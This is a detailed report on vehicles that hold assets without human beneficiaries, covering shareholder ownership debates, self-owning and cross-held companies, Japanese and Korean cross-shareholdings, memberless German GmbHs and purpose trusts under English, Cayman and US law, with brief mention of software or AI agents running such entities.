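# Corporate Control Without Human Beneficiaries: Self-Owned Companies, Purpose Foundations, DAOs and Machine-Run Funds

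## Who owns, who controls and who benefits

Companies, trusts and foundations are legal arrangements, or "vehicles", that hold assets apart from the people who set them up. Most vehicles hold their assets for somebody. A company pays dividends to its shareholders, for example, and a family trust might pay a grandchild's school fees. But the law also allows vehicles that hold assets for no person at all, of which charities are the most familiar. Lawyers have worked out more unusual ones, such as companies that continue after their last member has left. AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as making payments) can now do part of the work of running them.

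Asking whether control over assets might move toward such vehicles requires distinguishing between owner, manager and beneficiary. One person fills all three roles in a corner shop, but long before anyone thought of having software run a business, companies already allowed different people to fill them.

### The company as a legal person

A company is a legal person. It can own land, sign contracts, borrow money and go to court in its own name, and it continues to exist after its shareholders die or sell their shares. A bakery with its ovens, staff and regular customers is a firm, and the company is the legal person that owns the ovens and employs the staff. Robé (2011), in *The Legal Structure of the Firm*, complained that writers on the theory of the firm very often confuse the two.

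A company is useful partly because it saves paperwork. In a partnership every partner is a party to every contract, so the signatures have to be redone whenever a partner dies or leaves. The economist Iwai (1999), in *Persons, Things and Corporations*, calculated that a partnership with N investors and M outside parties (suppliers, lenders, customers) has N × M relations to maintain, while a company needs only N + M. With 100 investors and 500 outsiders, that is 600 relations instead of 50,000.

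Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts. Iwai treats this as the other side of legal personality. If the company's assets are not the shareholders' assets, then the shareholders' assets are not the company's either. A second protection stops a shareholder's personal creditors from seizing the company's assets, such as its machines. In *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, the economist Langlois (2026) follows the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman in thinking that this second protection is the one that matters. A company could agree limited liability with its known lenders by contract, but nobody could bargain with every present and future creditor of every shareholder, so the second protection has to come from the law. It keeps the company's assets together whatever happens to the people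 around it, and a vehicle with no people around it could hardly exist without that protection.

A company's members are usually its shareholders, though companies that issue no shares also have members. Shareholders hold the residual claim, the right to whatever is left after the company pays its debts and costs. The board of directors has the legal power to act for the company and delegates its daily running to managers. In Delaware, the US state whose company law Open Casebook uses for its introductory course, each share by default carries one vote and an equal part of any payout, but the board decides whether to make one.

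Directors are fiduciaries of the company rather than agents of its shareholders, a distinction Iwai emphasizes. A fiduciary holds power that may be used only for someone else's good. Iwai's model case is a doctor operating on an unconscious patient, who cannot give orders or check the work. An agent, by contrast, takes instructions, and the person who hired him can dismiss him and do the job herself. Shareholders can vote out every director, but they cannot abolish the board.

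### Two ownership relations

A shareholder who takes a product from the company's factory without permission is stealing, because the product belongs to the company and the shareholder owns only a piece of the company. Iwai builds his account on this fact. An unincorporated corner shop involves one ownership relation, but an incorporated business involves two: the shareholders own the company, and the company owns the assets. The company is therefore in the position of a person when it owns assets and of a thing when shareholders own it.

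A company's shares and its assets have separate prices, which can differ. A corporate raider profits from the difference by buying a majority of the shares when they are cheap, then selling the assets or running them better. With more than half the votes, the raider can direct policy or dissolve the company. Shareholders still own the company and the company still owns the assets, but in practice one person owns both.

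A company can both own things and be owned, so one company can own another. A subsidiary is a company controlled by another company, its parent, usually because the parent holds most of its shares. In 1889 New Jersey legalised companies formed to hold other companies' shares, and pyramids of them soon followed elsewhere. Iwai still finds a person or a group of people at the top of a pyramid. To find out whom a vehicle serves, one has to trace its chain of owners until it reaches people, though it can also never reach them, such as when companies own one another in a ring.

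### The case that shareholders own only their shares

Most legal scholars reject the upper of Iwai's two relations, in which shareholders own the company. Wallace (2024), who sides with Iwai, reports in *The Reality of Shareholder Ownership* that they do so "almost uniformly". On their view, a shareholder owns only a share, which is a bundle of rights to vote, to receive any dividends the board declares, and to take part of what remains when the company closes. They argue that nobody owns the company itself, because it is a legal person and persons are not property.

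There are good arguments that shareholders do not own the company. They have few of the rights or burdens of an ordinary owner, since the company owns its own property, they are not liable for its debts, and the directors do not take orders from them. Langlois reports that the economist John Kay tested Amazon's shareholders against eleven marks of ownership listed by the jurist A. M. Honoré. Two fitted, three fitted in part and six did not fit. An English appeal judge took the same view of shareholders in the 1940s. *The Modern Corporation Statement on Company Law* (Stout and Gramitto Ricci, 2016), which Wallace cites in support of this view, presents its summary of the fundamentals as good law in almost all jurisdictions. *It's the End of Corporate Law as We Know It*, in Business Law Today, argues most bluntly that a shareholder cannot be the company's owner because she risks arrest if she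 walks onto its land without permission.

That last argument fails because, like Iwai's gadget, it proves only that the company owns the land. A post published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017) makes the corresponding point about continental European law, which treats the company as a separate patrimony, a pool of assets distinct from anyone's personal property. Shareholders may not use the assets in the pool, but this does not show that they do not own the pool itself.

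Wallace answers the other arguments with the example of Roman slaves, who ran shops, banks and farms with a fund of their own, the *peculium*. The master was liable for the slave's business debts only up to the value of that fund, and a slave trading independently was not the master's agent. These slaves had all three features that supposedly rule out ownership, yet they were still property. This defeats the claim that a legal person cannot have an owner, but it does not show that shareholders own companies. For that, Wallace can point to Australia's Corporations Act, which expressly states that they do. In the House of Lords in 2003, Lord Millett described a company as both a person and a thing its shareholders own, although Langlois regards the English remarks on both sides as asides, not rulings.

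Langlois defines ownership as the right to make the decisions that no contract has settled, together with a claim to at least some of the residual income. Shareholders as a group have both, so they own the company by his definition, though mostly not by Honoré's list. Much of the dispute is therefore about the definition, and this report does not need to settle it, because both sides agree that shareholders receive what is left over. Business Law Today, for example, denies that shareholders are owners but calls them residual claimants.

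It is more useful to define an ownerless vehicle as one in which no human holds the residual claim, directly or through other entities, than as a company that nobody owns. Under the second definition, most scholars would have to call every listed company ownerless, including those whose profits go straight to pensioners.

### Trusts and foundations

A trust is not a legal person. Someone transfers assets to a trustee, who legally owns them but must use them for the beneficiaries, the people with a right to the income or the assets. If the trustee spends the money on himself, the beneficiaries can take him to court. A trust set up for a purpose instead of for named people has no beneficiaries to do this. A public official usually enforces charitable trusts, and the statutes that allow other purpose trusts commonly require an enforcer, whose job is to make sure the trustee carries out the purpose.

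A foundation is a legal person, like a company, but it has no shareholders. A founder gives it assets and a charter, and a board uses the assets according to the charter. Some foundations pay a family, while others pay no surplus to anyone. The latter resemble the nonprofit corporations that Langlois describes as having no owner, because they do not distribute their residual income and their boards have final control over their assets. He counts medieval monasteries, guilds and universities as early examples.

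Legal labels are a poor guide to who owns, controls or benefits from an organization. After an Act of Parliament in 1720 made company charters very hard to get in England, businesses put their property in the names of trustees and got most of the effects of incorporation without a charter.

### How control parts from ownership

Even where shareholders hold the residual claim, they may not be in charge. The classic account is Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Someone with one share in a million gains almost nothing by studying the company and cannot swing a vote, so she doesn't get involved, and neither do the other small shareholders. Power passes to whoever can in practice choose the board. Langlois thinks later economists misread the book as being about salaried managers who serve their own interests. By control Berle and Means meant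 the power to select directors, and in the early 1930s only a handful of companies, such as AT&T and the Pennsylvania Railroad, had truly scattered shareholders. Elsewhere a family, a large shareholder or a bank such as J. P. Morgan's picked the board, and the danger was that whoever picked it would profit at the small shareholders' expense. On either reading, the separation of ownership and control is reversible, because a bidder can regain control by buying enough voting shares. This is not possible in a vehicle without shares, because a bidder has nothing to buy.

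### Three questions to ask of any vehicle

Since neither the legal form nor the word "owner" settles the matter, it is better to ask of each vehicle:

1. Who receives the residual, after following any chain of companies and trusts to its end?
2. Who decides what the vehicle does with its assets, and who chooses the people or programs that decide?
3. Who can amend its rules or bring it to an end?

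| Vehicle | Who receives the residual | Who decides | Who can amend or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family firm | The family | The family | The family |
| Listed company | Shareholders, many of them through pension funds | The board and managers; shareholders can replace the board | Shareholders by vote, usually on the board's proposal |
| Charity | Nobody | The trustees or board | The board, within limits set by a regulator or court |
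| Company run by software for one human owner | The owner | Software from day to day, the owner in the last resort | The owner |

The charity has "nobody" in its first column because no one holds a residual claim on it, which makes it a very ordinary example of an ownerless vehicle. Patients and students benefit from hospitals and universities, but they have no claim to the surplus, and if the charity closes, what remains normally goes to another charity.

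Open Casebook explains incorporation using a pizza place. Mike is its only shareholder, its director and its chief executive, so for many practical purposes it makes no difference whether he owns the shop outright or through the company. If software ordered the flour, set the prices and paid the wages, Mike would still receive all the profit. He would also keep control in the full sense, which includes choosing who decides, because he could switch the software off. If he gave up that power too, through some binding arrangement, software would control the company, but Mike would still own it and receive its profits. The absence of human managers is therefore not enough to establish whether a business has human beneficiaries.

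Removing a company's human owners still leaves its human managers in control, with more power than before. Iwai imagines a company that holds a majority of its own shares, has no loans, and deals with workers, suppliers and customers at arm's length. The only humans left inside are the directors and officers. No controlling shareholder can dismiss them, and no bidder or bank threatens them. Any bonus scheme meant to keep them honest would be a contract with themselves, so only the law of fiduciary duty restrains them.

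The third question is needed because the answers to the first two can be temporary. If a founder can later rewrite a foundation's charter and take the money, the foundation is only temporarily ownerless, even if it pays nobody today. Debt can have a similar effect. Iwai notes that when a company nears default, its creditors in effect acquire the residual rights over its assets. What those creditors recover usually goes to people, directly or indirectly.

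### What would count as migration

These questions make it possible, in principle, to measure a "migration" of control away from humans. The broad measure is the share of all assets for which the answer to the first question is "no human". The strict measure is the share for which the answer to all three questions is "no human". Today's charities count only toward the broad measure, because they have human boards.

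Assets must be counted once, at the bottom of the ownership chain, with the residual claim traced upward. If a foundation owns a holding company that owns a factory, adding up the three balance sheets counts the factory three times. Where a foundation holds 60% of a company's shares and private investors hold 40%, it is reasonable to put 60% of the company's net assets in the "no human" column. Counting vehicles instead of assets would mislead badly. Wallace cites official Australian figures of around 2,000 listed companies and more than 250,000 incorporated nonprofits, but this ratio of over a hundred to one does not measure how assets are divided between them.

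Charities, universities and foundations already hold a great deal, so the broad share starts well above zero, and only a rise in it would count as migration. It could rise without anyone founding a new kind of vehicle. If university endowments grew at 8% a year while total assets grew at 4%, the broad share would climb steadily, but human trustees would still be in charge and the strict share would not change.

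## Companies that own themselves or each other

In his 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*, the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company with no people in it. Reyes (2021) retells the story in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*. Rupert Personless and several partners set up Personless Corporation to make small widgets. The company hires workers, opens factories and sells shares to the public. Its shareholders multiply, the founders retire, and professional managers take over. This ordinary listed company then buys back all its shares, dismisses all its employees and hands all management powers to computers.

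Dan-Cohen argued that this last change would make almost no difference to the company's legal status. It could still enforce its contracts and property rights, and would still have to keep its side of a bargain. In the story it also gives to local charities and supports political candidates who favour its business, just as it did under human managers. He concluded that "intelligent machine" is a better metaphor for an organization than "person", because lawyers who call a company a person can treat it like an individual without ever looking at how it works. He was criticizing the doctrine of corporate rights, not predicting that anyone would build such a company.

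Reyes reports that another legal scholar, Elizabeth Pollman, found the metaphor implausible because it requires a corporation without human involvement. Reyes replies that blockchains and machine learning now make something close to one possible. This is a good answer about managers and staff, but it doesn't address the shareholders. A company that automated everything and kept its shareholders would be a larger version of Mike's software-run pizza place, with all the profit still going to people. Personless Corporation is ownerless only because of the buyback, which doesn't require computers.

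### Buying out the last shareholder

Shares that a company has bought back and still holds are its treasury shares. The remaining shareholders are entitled to all of any payout, so a company with 60% of its shares in treasury is not 60% self-owned. If Anna holds six of a company's 100 shares and the company buys 40 from other people, she then holds six of the 60 shares still outside, and her part of any payout rises from 6% to 10%. If the company buys 99 shares, whoever holds the last one is entitled to everything. Human ownership becomes more concentrated with each purchase and ends only when the company buys the last outside share.

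Buying out every shareholder at a fair price also uses up the company's entire value. If the company in this example is worth $100 million, a fair price is $1 million a share. It has $1 million left after 99 purchases and nothing after the hundredth.

When a company borrows to buy out its shareholders, its future profits go to the lenders instead. If the company is worth $100 million, that is what its future profits are worth today, and repaying a $100 million loan will take those same profits. A self-owned company ends up with substantial wealth only if its profits turn out better than the price implied, or if the shareholders sell for too little or give their shares away. Founders who want to give their shares away can use a foundation instead.

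The law also limits a company's ability to own itself. Iwai surveyed the rules of the 1990s and found that Germany and France prohibited buybacks in principle, that Britain had done so until 1980, and that Japan had only partly lifted its ban in 1995. Where the law allowed buybacks, they could not reduce the company's capital. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for US state law, shares that a company reacquires become authorised but unissued again, as if it had never sold them. Nobody holds those shares, so a company under that rule cannot own even part of itself.

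### Why a company cannot vote its own shares

Iwai's self-owning company had to be able to vote its own shares, so that its directors could use the company's majority to re-elect themselves. Delaware law prevents this. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) quotes Section 160(c) of the state's General Corporation Law, which denies a vote to shares that belong to the company itself and excludes them from the quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid meeting. The same rule applies to shares held by another corporation if the company holds, directly or indirectly, a majority of the votes in that corporation's board elections. Bayern explains that directors could otherwise use such shares to secure their own control.

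Under this rule, a company that holds 60 of its own 100 shares cannot vote them. Outside shareholders hold the other 40 votes, and 21 of those are enough to choose the board, so the buyback has made the directors easier to remove.

Two companies might try to own themselves through each other, since neither can do so alone. In Iwai's simplest example, A holds a majority of B's shares and B holds a majority of A's. Section 160(c) is also aimed at this arrangement. If each company holds 60% of the other, each is the other's majority-controlled subsidiary, and on the natural reading neither can vote those shares. The outside holders of the remaining 40% of each company therefore elect its board.

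The Delaware rule, however, applies only when one company holds a majority of the other, so if A and B each held 45% of the other, both could vote all of those shares. A 45% block is often enough to win a shareholder vote, since many small shareholders don't vote. The rule also restricts only voting and does not force a subsidiary to sell its parent's shares. Finally, it covers only corporations. Bayern points out that the typical LLC statute has no such ban, so two LLCs could be each other's only members.

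Other countries are stricter. Iwai lists Britain, Germany, France, Sweden and Japan among those that generally forbid a subsidiary to hold any of its parent's shares. According to Bayern, Burri and colleagues in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Swiss law does not let a corporation own all its own shares, directly or in a circle through subsidiaries. This is because a Swiss corporation must hold a shareholders' meeting every year but may not vote its own shares, so nobody could vote at the meeting if it owned them all. It also may not normally buy back more than 10% of its capital, although the penalties for doing so are limited.

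### Twelve firms that hold one another

Iwai thought that companies could get around all such limits by forming a large enough group. Suppose twelve firms each hold 5% of every other firm and none of their own shares. The other eleven firms then hold 11 × 5% = 55% of each firm's votes. No single firm holds close to a majority of any other, so section 160(c), as worded, does not apply. The 5% stakes also comply with the limits Iwai cites, such as the 5% cap on a Japanese bank's stake in a domestic company and the French rule that a company may not hold shares in another that owns more than 10% of it.

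Lowering the ceiling on how much of another company each firm can hold only increases the number of firms needed. With a 1% ceiling, 52 firms are enough, because the other 51 can together own 51% of each one. With a 0.5% ceiling, it takes 102. Iwai concluded that it is practically impossible to stop companies from becoming their own owners if they wish to.

But no single firm controls the 55%, which remains a majority bloc only as long as eleven separate boards vote the same way. A raider who buys every outside share of one firm has 45%. If one partner sells him its 5%, he has exactly half the votes, and if a second sells, he has 55% and can replace the board. The partners have a reason to refuse, since their own directors depend on the same protection, but a partner that badly needs cash also has a reason to sell.

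A legislature could also add together all the shares held by firms that hold shares in one another, and limit the total instead of each stake. Iwai's arithmetic shows how firms can get around a limit on single stakes, but that method would not work on the total. Someone would still have to decide which firms belong to the group.

### Where the money goes

The twelve firms control a majority of the votes, but they keep none of the money if they pay out what they receive.

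Let each firm earn E from its own business, and let c be the fraction of its shares that the rest of the group holds, here 0.55. Call the total dividend that each firm pays D. A firm receives 5% of D from each of the eleven others, which comes to cD. If it pays out everything it gets, then

D = E + cD, and therefore (1 − c)D = E.

Outsiders hold the fraction 1 − c of each firm's shares, so the left side of the second equation is what they are paid. They have 45% of the votes but receive all the earnings.

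Suppose that each firm earns $90 million and pays it all out as dividends. Outsiders get 45%, or $40.5 million, and the other $49.5 million goes to partner firms. Each firm also receives $49.5 million from its partners and pays that out too, with 45% again going to outsiders. This repeats with a smaller amount each round. Over all the rounds, each firm pays $200 million in dividends, of which $110 million goes to other members of the group and $90 million goes to outsiders.

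The result doesn't depend on the 55%. With the same $90 million of earnings, it comes out as follows:

| Part of each firm held inside the group | Total dividends per firm | Paid to other firms in the group | Paid to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $90 million | $0 | $90 million |
| 55% | $200 million | $110 million | $90 million |
| 90% | $900 million | $810 million | $90 million |
| 99% | $9 billion | $8.91 billion | $90 million |
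| 100% | No finite answer | Everything | $0 |

At c = 1 the equation becomes D = E + D, which has no solution unless the firms earn nothing. Each firm can pay out all its cash, but it gets the same amount back from its partners and earns another E each year. All twelve firms are truly ownerless vehicles, because no outside shareholder exists to receive dividends. Money can leave the group only as wages, taxes, gifts or payments to suppliers, and the rest accumulates.

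The jump in the last row matters for any attempt to measure migration. A group could raise its internal holdings from 55% to 99% over several decades while the proportion of its assets with no human residual claimant stayed at zero. That proportion would go to 100% only when the last outside shares were sold. Buying those shares at a fair price would empty the firms, because the remaining 1% carries a claim to everything the group owns, just as buying back all its own shares empties a single company.

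To have no human beneficiary, the circle must also have no human shareholder in any of its companies. Suppose B owns all of A, A owns 99% of B, and one person owns the other 1% of B. No human owns shares in A, but A's profits go to B, and the 99% of B's payouts that goes to A returns to B to be paid out again. If everything is paid out, that person eventually receives all the earnings of both companies.

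Companies don't have to pay out everything they receive, and their boards decide how much to pay. Suppose each of the twelve firms pays out half of what it receives, including dividends from its partners. Outsiders then get only about $28 million a year of each firm's $90 million, or 31%, because every firm the money passes through keeps half of it. The other $62 million stays in the firms. It still belongs to the outsiders in the sense that it raises the value of their shares, and they would receive it if the firms closed. But they can't outvote the boards, so cross-holding can delay payment for a very long time.

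Cross-ownership also inflates the apparent size of the group. If each firm has $900 million of net assets apart from its shares in the others, and the market values it at the worth of everything it owns, the same equation gives it a value of $2 billion. The twelve firms together would have a market value of $24 billion but only $10.8 billion of factories, cash and other assets. Adding up the market values and assigning 55% of them to "companies" would make more than $13 billion seem to have no human owner, even though all of the actual assets would have human owners.

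Writers have long disagreed about what to call a company that wholly owns itself. Dan-Cohen called it ownerless, and Martin Wolff, an earlier writer, compared it to a foundation. Iwai rejects both descriptions because he sees a company as a legal thing, which must have an owner, and here the owner is the company itself. He regards it as the most complete person that company law can produce. Wolff's comparison better explains what happens to the money, because the company has no owner other than itself to pay.

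### Japan and South Korea

Japan came closest to putting Iwai's arithmetic into practice. Before the Second World War, its large business groups, the *zaibatsu*, were pyramids with a family at the top. After the occupation authorities broke them up, banks and industrial companies bought stakes in one another, partly to keep raiders out. Iwai writes that, among the advanced economies, Japan's companies come closest to being their own masters. He says their managers aim mainly to keep the company in business and expand it, whereas the traditional American assumption is that a company exists to make money for its shareholders.

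Wallace takes the comparison with Roman slavery literally. He argues that for-profit companies harm workers and the environment because their shareholders own them and compel them to maximise profit, and that the law should set the companies free. Cross-holding in Japan is a partial test of this proposal, because it freed managers from much shareholder pressure but left outside shareholders with their financial claim on the companies. If Iwai is right about what the managers did with their freedom, a company released from its shareholders may well pursue its own growth, which isn't obviously better for everyone else.

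The Japanese arrangement has also proved reversible. After share prices collapsed in the 1990s, banks that needed capital sold their stakes. A 2001 law capped banks' shareholdings relative to their capital, and since 2015 listed companies have faced pressure under the corporate governance code to justify the holdings they keep. Companies have sold most of the old cross-holdings, but substantial ones remain, particularly around some large industrial groups.

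In South Korea, cross-holdings have served families more than managers. The founding family of a *chaebol*, a large business group, typically holds a modest stake in a few key companies, which hold shares in the rest. Sometimes these holdings form a ring. The best-known has long been Hyundai's, in which the parts maker Mobis holds shares in Hyundai Motor, Hyundai Motor holds shares in Kia, and Kia holds shares in Mobis. Korean law forbids companies in the largest groups to hold each other's shares directly, and since 2014 it has also forbidden them to create new rings. These rules apply to the group as a whole, but regulators identify a group by finding whoever controls it, so the rules would be harder to apply to twelve independent firms that held each other's shares with no family behind them.

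The Korean families have also used treasury shares to keep control. A company can't vote the shares it holds in itself, but the shares regain their votes when it sells them, so a board facing a takeover could sell them to a friendly company. In February 2026 the National Assembly revised the Commercial Act to end this. Companies must cancel newly acquired treasury shares within a year and, as a rule, those they already held within eighteen months. They can keep some for purposes such as paying employees if shareholders approve a plan every year.

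Cancelling a treasury share doesn't reduce the money a company has to spend or change any outside holder's fraction of the payouts, but it removes the board's power to choose who gets the share next. The Korean reform and the Japanese sales both move control back toward outside shareholders. If listed companies were drifting toward self-ownership, one would expect the opposite.

### Chains of subsidiaries

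A chain of ownership without a loop is simpler because subsidiaries add no beneficiaries of their own, so the only beneficiary is the one at the top. If a woman owns the first company in a chain of a hundred, she may be hard to find, and tax or regulation might take some of the surplus at each level, but the rest still goes to her.

A chain of companies can give the person at the top control that exceeds her share of the profits. Suppose she holds 60% of the first company, which holds 60% of the second, which holds 60% of the third. She can choose the board at every level, but her share of the third company's profits is only 60% × 60% × 60%, or 21.6%. The other 78.4% goes to the outside shareholders at the three levels. The *zaibatsu* and Italy's family empires, which Iwai mentions, used such pyramids to run very large businesses on a family's limited capital.

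Stacking companies is therefore not enough to make an ownerless vehicle. Either the top of the stack must already be ownerless, as when a charitable foundation holds the shares, or the chain must loop back on itself with no outside shareholder at any point. A company whose registered owner is another company, in a country that keeps ownership records secret, usually belongs to someone who wants to stay anonymous, though it may look ownerless.

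### The German company with no members

German lawyers have argued for more than a century about what happens when a company loses its last outside holder. Their example is the GmbH, the German limited liability company, which dates from 1892 and is the usual form for a private business. Since 1980, one person has been able to form a GmbH alone. Lawyers call this an *Ein-Mann-GmbH* (one-man company), and a GmbH that has lost its only member a *Kein-Mann-GmbH* (no-man company).

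Nobody can found a company of this kind, because the statute requires at least one founder. But Bayern and colleagues describe several ways an existing company can become one. It can acquire all its own shares, or the sole member's shares can be forfeited or redeemed. It can also inherit the shares if the sole member leaves them to it in his will. German lawyers consider such a company to have no member, although on Iwai's theory it would be its own member. These companies have had little importance in practice, but the debate about them, which Max Hachenburg opened in 1915, has lasted because lawyers have to decide what a company is in order to answer it.

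The strictest view is that a GmbH cannot exist without members, so any act that would leave it with none is void. This is hard to accept when the last member dies and has named the company as his heir. His shares have to go to someone, and the law of succession may itself require the transfer. Declaring the transfer void would override a legitimate act because of an awkward consequence.

Hachenburg went to the other extreme and held that the corporate shell could survive indefinitely without members. A few later writers have agreed, but most have disagreed, giving three main reasons.

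One argument is that a GmbH is by nature an association of members, so a GmbH permanently without members is a contradiction. Bayern and colleagues call this somewhat circular, and it is, because the dispute is about whether a GmbH must always have members.

Another objection is that a memberless GmbH would be a way around the law of foundations. This seems a much better argument, although some German writers dispute it. The foundation is the existing legal form for assets that serve a purpose and have no owner, and the law attaches conditions to it. In Switzerland, for example, a foundation needs a permissible purpose and is normally under permanent supervision by a public authority. If a businessman could get the same result by leaving his shares to his own company, anyone with good legal advice could avoid such conditions.

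The remaining objection is that a company without members has no functioning body to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues think software weakens this objection considerably, because an autonomous system can make decisions without any group of humans behind it. They accept that directors are still a difficulty, since the GmbH statute allows only natural persons to hold that office.

The reply from Bayern and colleagues works better for day-to-day management than for decisions that belong to the members. A GmbH that loses its last member may still have a managing director, who can keep ordering supplies and paying wages, and software could help with this work or do most of it. But nobody is left to make the members' decisions, such as replacing the director or changing the company's articles. Even if software could choose well, the law would also have to treat its output as a members'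 resolution, and no German rule that Bayern and colleagues cite does so.

The prevailing opinion, a middle position, is that a memberless GmbH can exist, but only for a transitional period before it is dissolved. The inheritance is therefore valid, and the company keeps its property and contracts during that period. Supporters of this view disagree about how dissolution begins. Some hold that it starts automatically when the last member is gone, and that the company can continue only if someone passes a specific resolution to continue it. They point out that this fixes a clear date and avoids arguments about how long a company may go without members. Others think there is only a duty to start dissolution proceedings by appointing a temporary director.

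The difference would matter most for a company that someone had deliberately emptied of members. Under the automatic rule, it would be in dissolution from its first day without members, whatever its managers or software did next. If there is only a duty to begin dissolution, someone has to act on it, and a company with no members has fewer people who might insist that this happen.

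## Foundations and trusts that serve a purpose

One German objection to the memberless GmbH was that the law already has a legal form, the foundation, for assets with a purpose and no owner. Purpose trusts do a similar job in English-speaking countries. Both are much older than any scheme for a self-owning company, and both have the weakness that if nobody has a right to the money, nobody has an obvious reason to go to court when the people in charge misuse it.

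### Why a private trust needs a beneficiary

In the 1804 English case *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, a woman had left the rest of her estate to the Bishop of Durham to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Her relatives challenged the gift, and the court held that the trust was void. *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On* (Morris, 2020) quotes the judge's reason: "an uncontrollable power of disposition would be ownership, and not a trust". If no one could take the bishop to court, he could do as he liked with the money, just as an owner can. But the woman had not meant to make him the owner, so the money went to her relatives.

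Under the beneficiary principle, a private trust needs somebody who is entitled to benefit from it and who can ask a court to enforce it. According to Morris, a trust for a private purpose can also fail in England if its purpose is too vague, if it lasts too long, or if it is capricious or impossible to administer.

The beneficiary principle defeated an early attempt to put a newspaper company beyond the control of owners. In 1945 the Astor family put nearly all the shares of *The Observer* into a trust. Its purposes, according to ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law*, included good relations between nations and the independence of newspapers. An English judge later held the trust void because nobody could enforce it and its purposes were too uncertain.

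Charitable trusts are the main exception to the rule that a trust needs a beneficiary who can sue, because the Attorney General can enforce them on behalf of the public. A charitable trust can also last forever, and the courts will not strike it down merely because its charitable purpose is vague. If the purpose becomes impossible, a court can redirect the money to a similar one under a power called *cy-près*. The purpose must be one that the law recognises as charitable, such as education or the relief of poverty, and it must normally benefit the public. The bishop's trust failed because "benevolence and liberality" could include spending that was not charitable.

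English courts have also tolerated a few private purpose trusts, mostly for animals and graves. In 1842 a court upheld a gift of £50 a year for the upkeep of a dead man's favourite black mare, because the person who would inherit whatever was left could hold the executor to it. Morris cites an objection by another lawyer, L. McKay, that this person gets more money if the mare gets less. Such a person has a reason to stop a trustee from stealing, but not to make him spend money on the purpose. In 1960 the Court of Appeal refused to add to this group of cases.

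In 1936 the manufacturer H. H. Martyn set up a trust to maintain a sports ground in Cheltenham, mainly for its employees' recreation. The employees owned no interest in the land, but in *Re Denley* (1969) the judge upheld the trust because they were identifiable people who would benefit from it, and he thought they could enforce it in court. Lawyers still argue about the decision, and Morris thinks it was wrong because the right to use a field is not the kind of interest that trust law requires. But no court has overruled it, and it allows a trust to serve a purpose if the purpose clearly helps particular people.

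### Replacing the beneficiary with an enforcer

The English trust lawyer David Hayton argued that a trust needs someone who can enforce it, but that this person need not be a beneficiary. The founder could appoint an enforcer who has no claim to the money and whose only job is to hold the trustee to the purpose.

Morris rejects this idea. The enforcer might neglect the job or conspire with the trustee to steal the money, and a second enforcer appointed to watch the first could do the same. Morris also takes up a question from the legal scholar Kelvin Low, who asks why a founder who knows someone more reliable than the trustee wouldn't make that person the trustee. The enforcer still has some use, because theft is harder when it takes two people. Charities show that an enforcer without a financial interest can work, but they rely on the Attorney General, and an important difference from a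 private enforcer is that the founder does not choose him.

Morris also objects that a founder who puts money into such a trust may place it beyond the reach of his creditors, and no beneficiary exists whose creditors could claim it instead. Morris quotes the legal scholar Lionel Smith, who calls the result "a fund of property that is unowned". The founder can also appoint himself enforcer and keep considerable influence over the money he has supposedly given away. Morris reports the opposing argument that people should be free to dispose of their property in elaborate ways.

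Several legislatures have accepted enforcers anyway. The Cayman Islands passed its Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) law in 1997, and the *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* incorporates it into the general trust statute. According to Mourant's *Cayman Islands*, a "STAR" trust can serve people, purposes or both, and the purposes need not be charitable. Mourant adds that the enforcer can demand information from the trustee and apply to the court, as a beneficiary of an ordinary trust could. The trustee must be, or include, a trust company with a Cayman licence, so a regulated business with human staff still holds the assets.

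The courts have rarely had to test this system. In 2024, when the STAR law was 27 years old, an enforcer asked the Cayman court to approve a "momentous" decision he proposed to take, and his counsel told the judge that no published judgment set out the principles for such a request. Because trusts are private, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an enforcer who never goes to court is doing the job at all.

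In the United States, section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most states have adopted in some form, allows private purpose trusts on much tighter terms. Vermont Statutes Online's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* is a typical version. The founder can name someone to enforce the trust, and a court appoints someone if the founder doesn't. Nobody can enforce the trust for more than 21 years. If the court decides that the trust has more property than its purpose needs, the surplus goes back to the founder or the founder's successors, unless the terms provide otherwise. Montana Code Annotated's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* (2023) has the same 21-year rule. The wording leaves open what a willing trustee may do after that. Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* closes this gap by ending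 the trust and listing who takes the property.

Delaware's rules are much looser. Under section 3556 of the Delaware Code, a trust can serve any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment". The founder can name an enforcer and give them the exclusive right to sue. Otherwise, someone with a particular interest in the purpose can ask the court to appoint an enforcer or remove one. The section sets no time limit. Delaware amended it again in 2025, according to Northern Trust, a bank that markets Delaware trusts.

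| | Cayman STAR trust | Uniform Trust Code section 409, as in Vermont | Delaware section 3556 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | An enforcer | A person the founder names, or else one the court appoints | A person the founder names, or else one the court appoints |
| How long it can last | No limit | Enforceable for 21 years | No limit in the section |
| What happens if the purpose fails | A court adapts the purpose if it can; otherwise the trust fails | Property the purpose does not need goes to the founder or the founder's successors, unless the terms provide otherwise | A court redirects the property in line with the founder's purposes, unless the terms provide otherwise |

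The rule in the bottom row largely determines whether the trust is an ownerless vehicle. Under Vermont's default rule, the founder's family has a claim to whatever the purpose does not need, so humans still hold the residual claim. Under Delaware's opposite default, set out in the Delaware Code's *Chapter 35. Trusts*, a purpose trust does not fail when its purpose becomes unlawful or can no longer be served, and the property does not go back to the founder. Instead, the court must find a use for it that fits what the founder wanted.

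But a Delaware founder can override this rule in the trust's terms and leave the remainder to his grandchildren. While he is alive, he can also change the purpose if the trustee and any enforcer agree, since the statute makes an exception for changes by consent. A trust that is ownerless on paper may therefore be ownerless only temporarily, and determining this requires reading its terms and knowing whether its founder is still alive.

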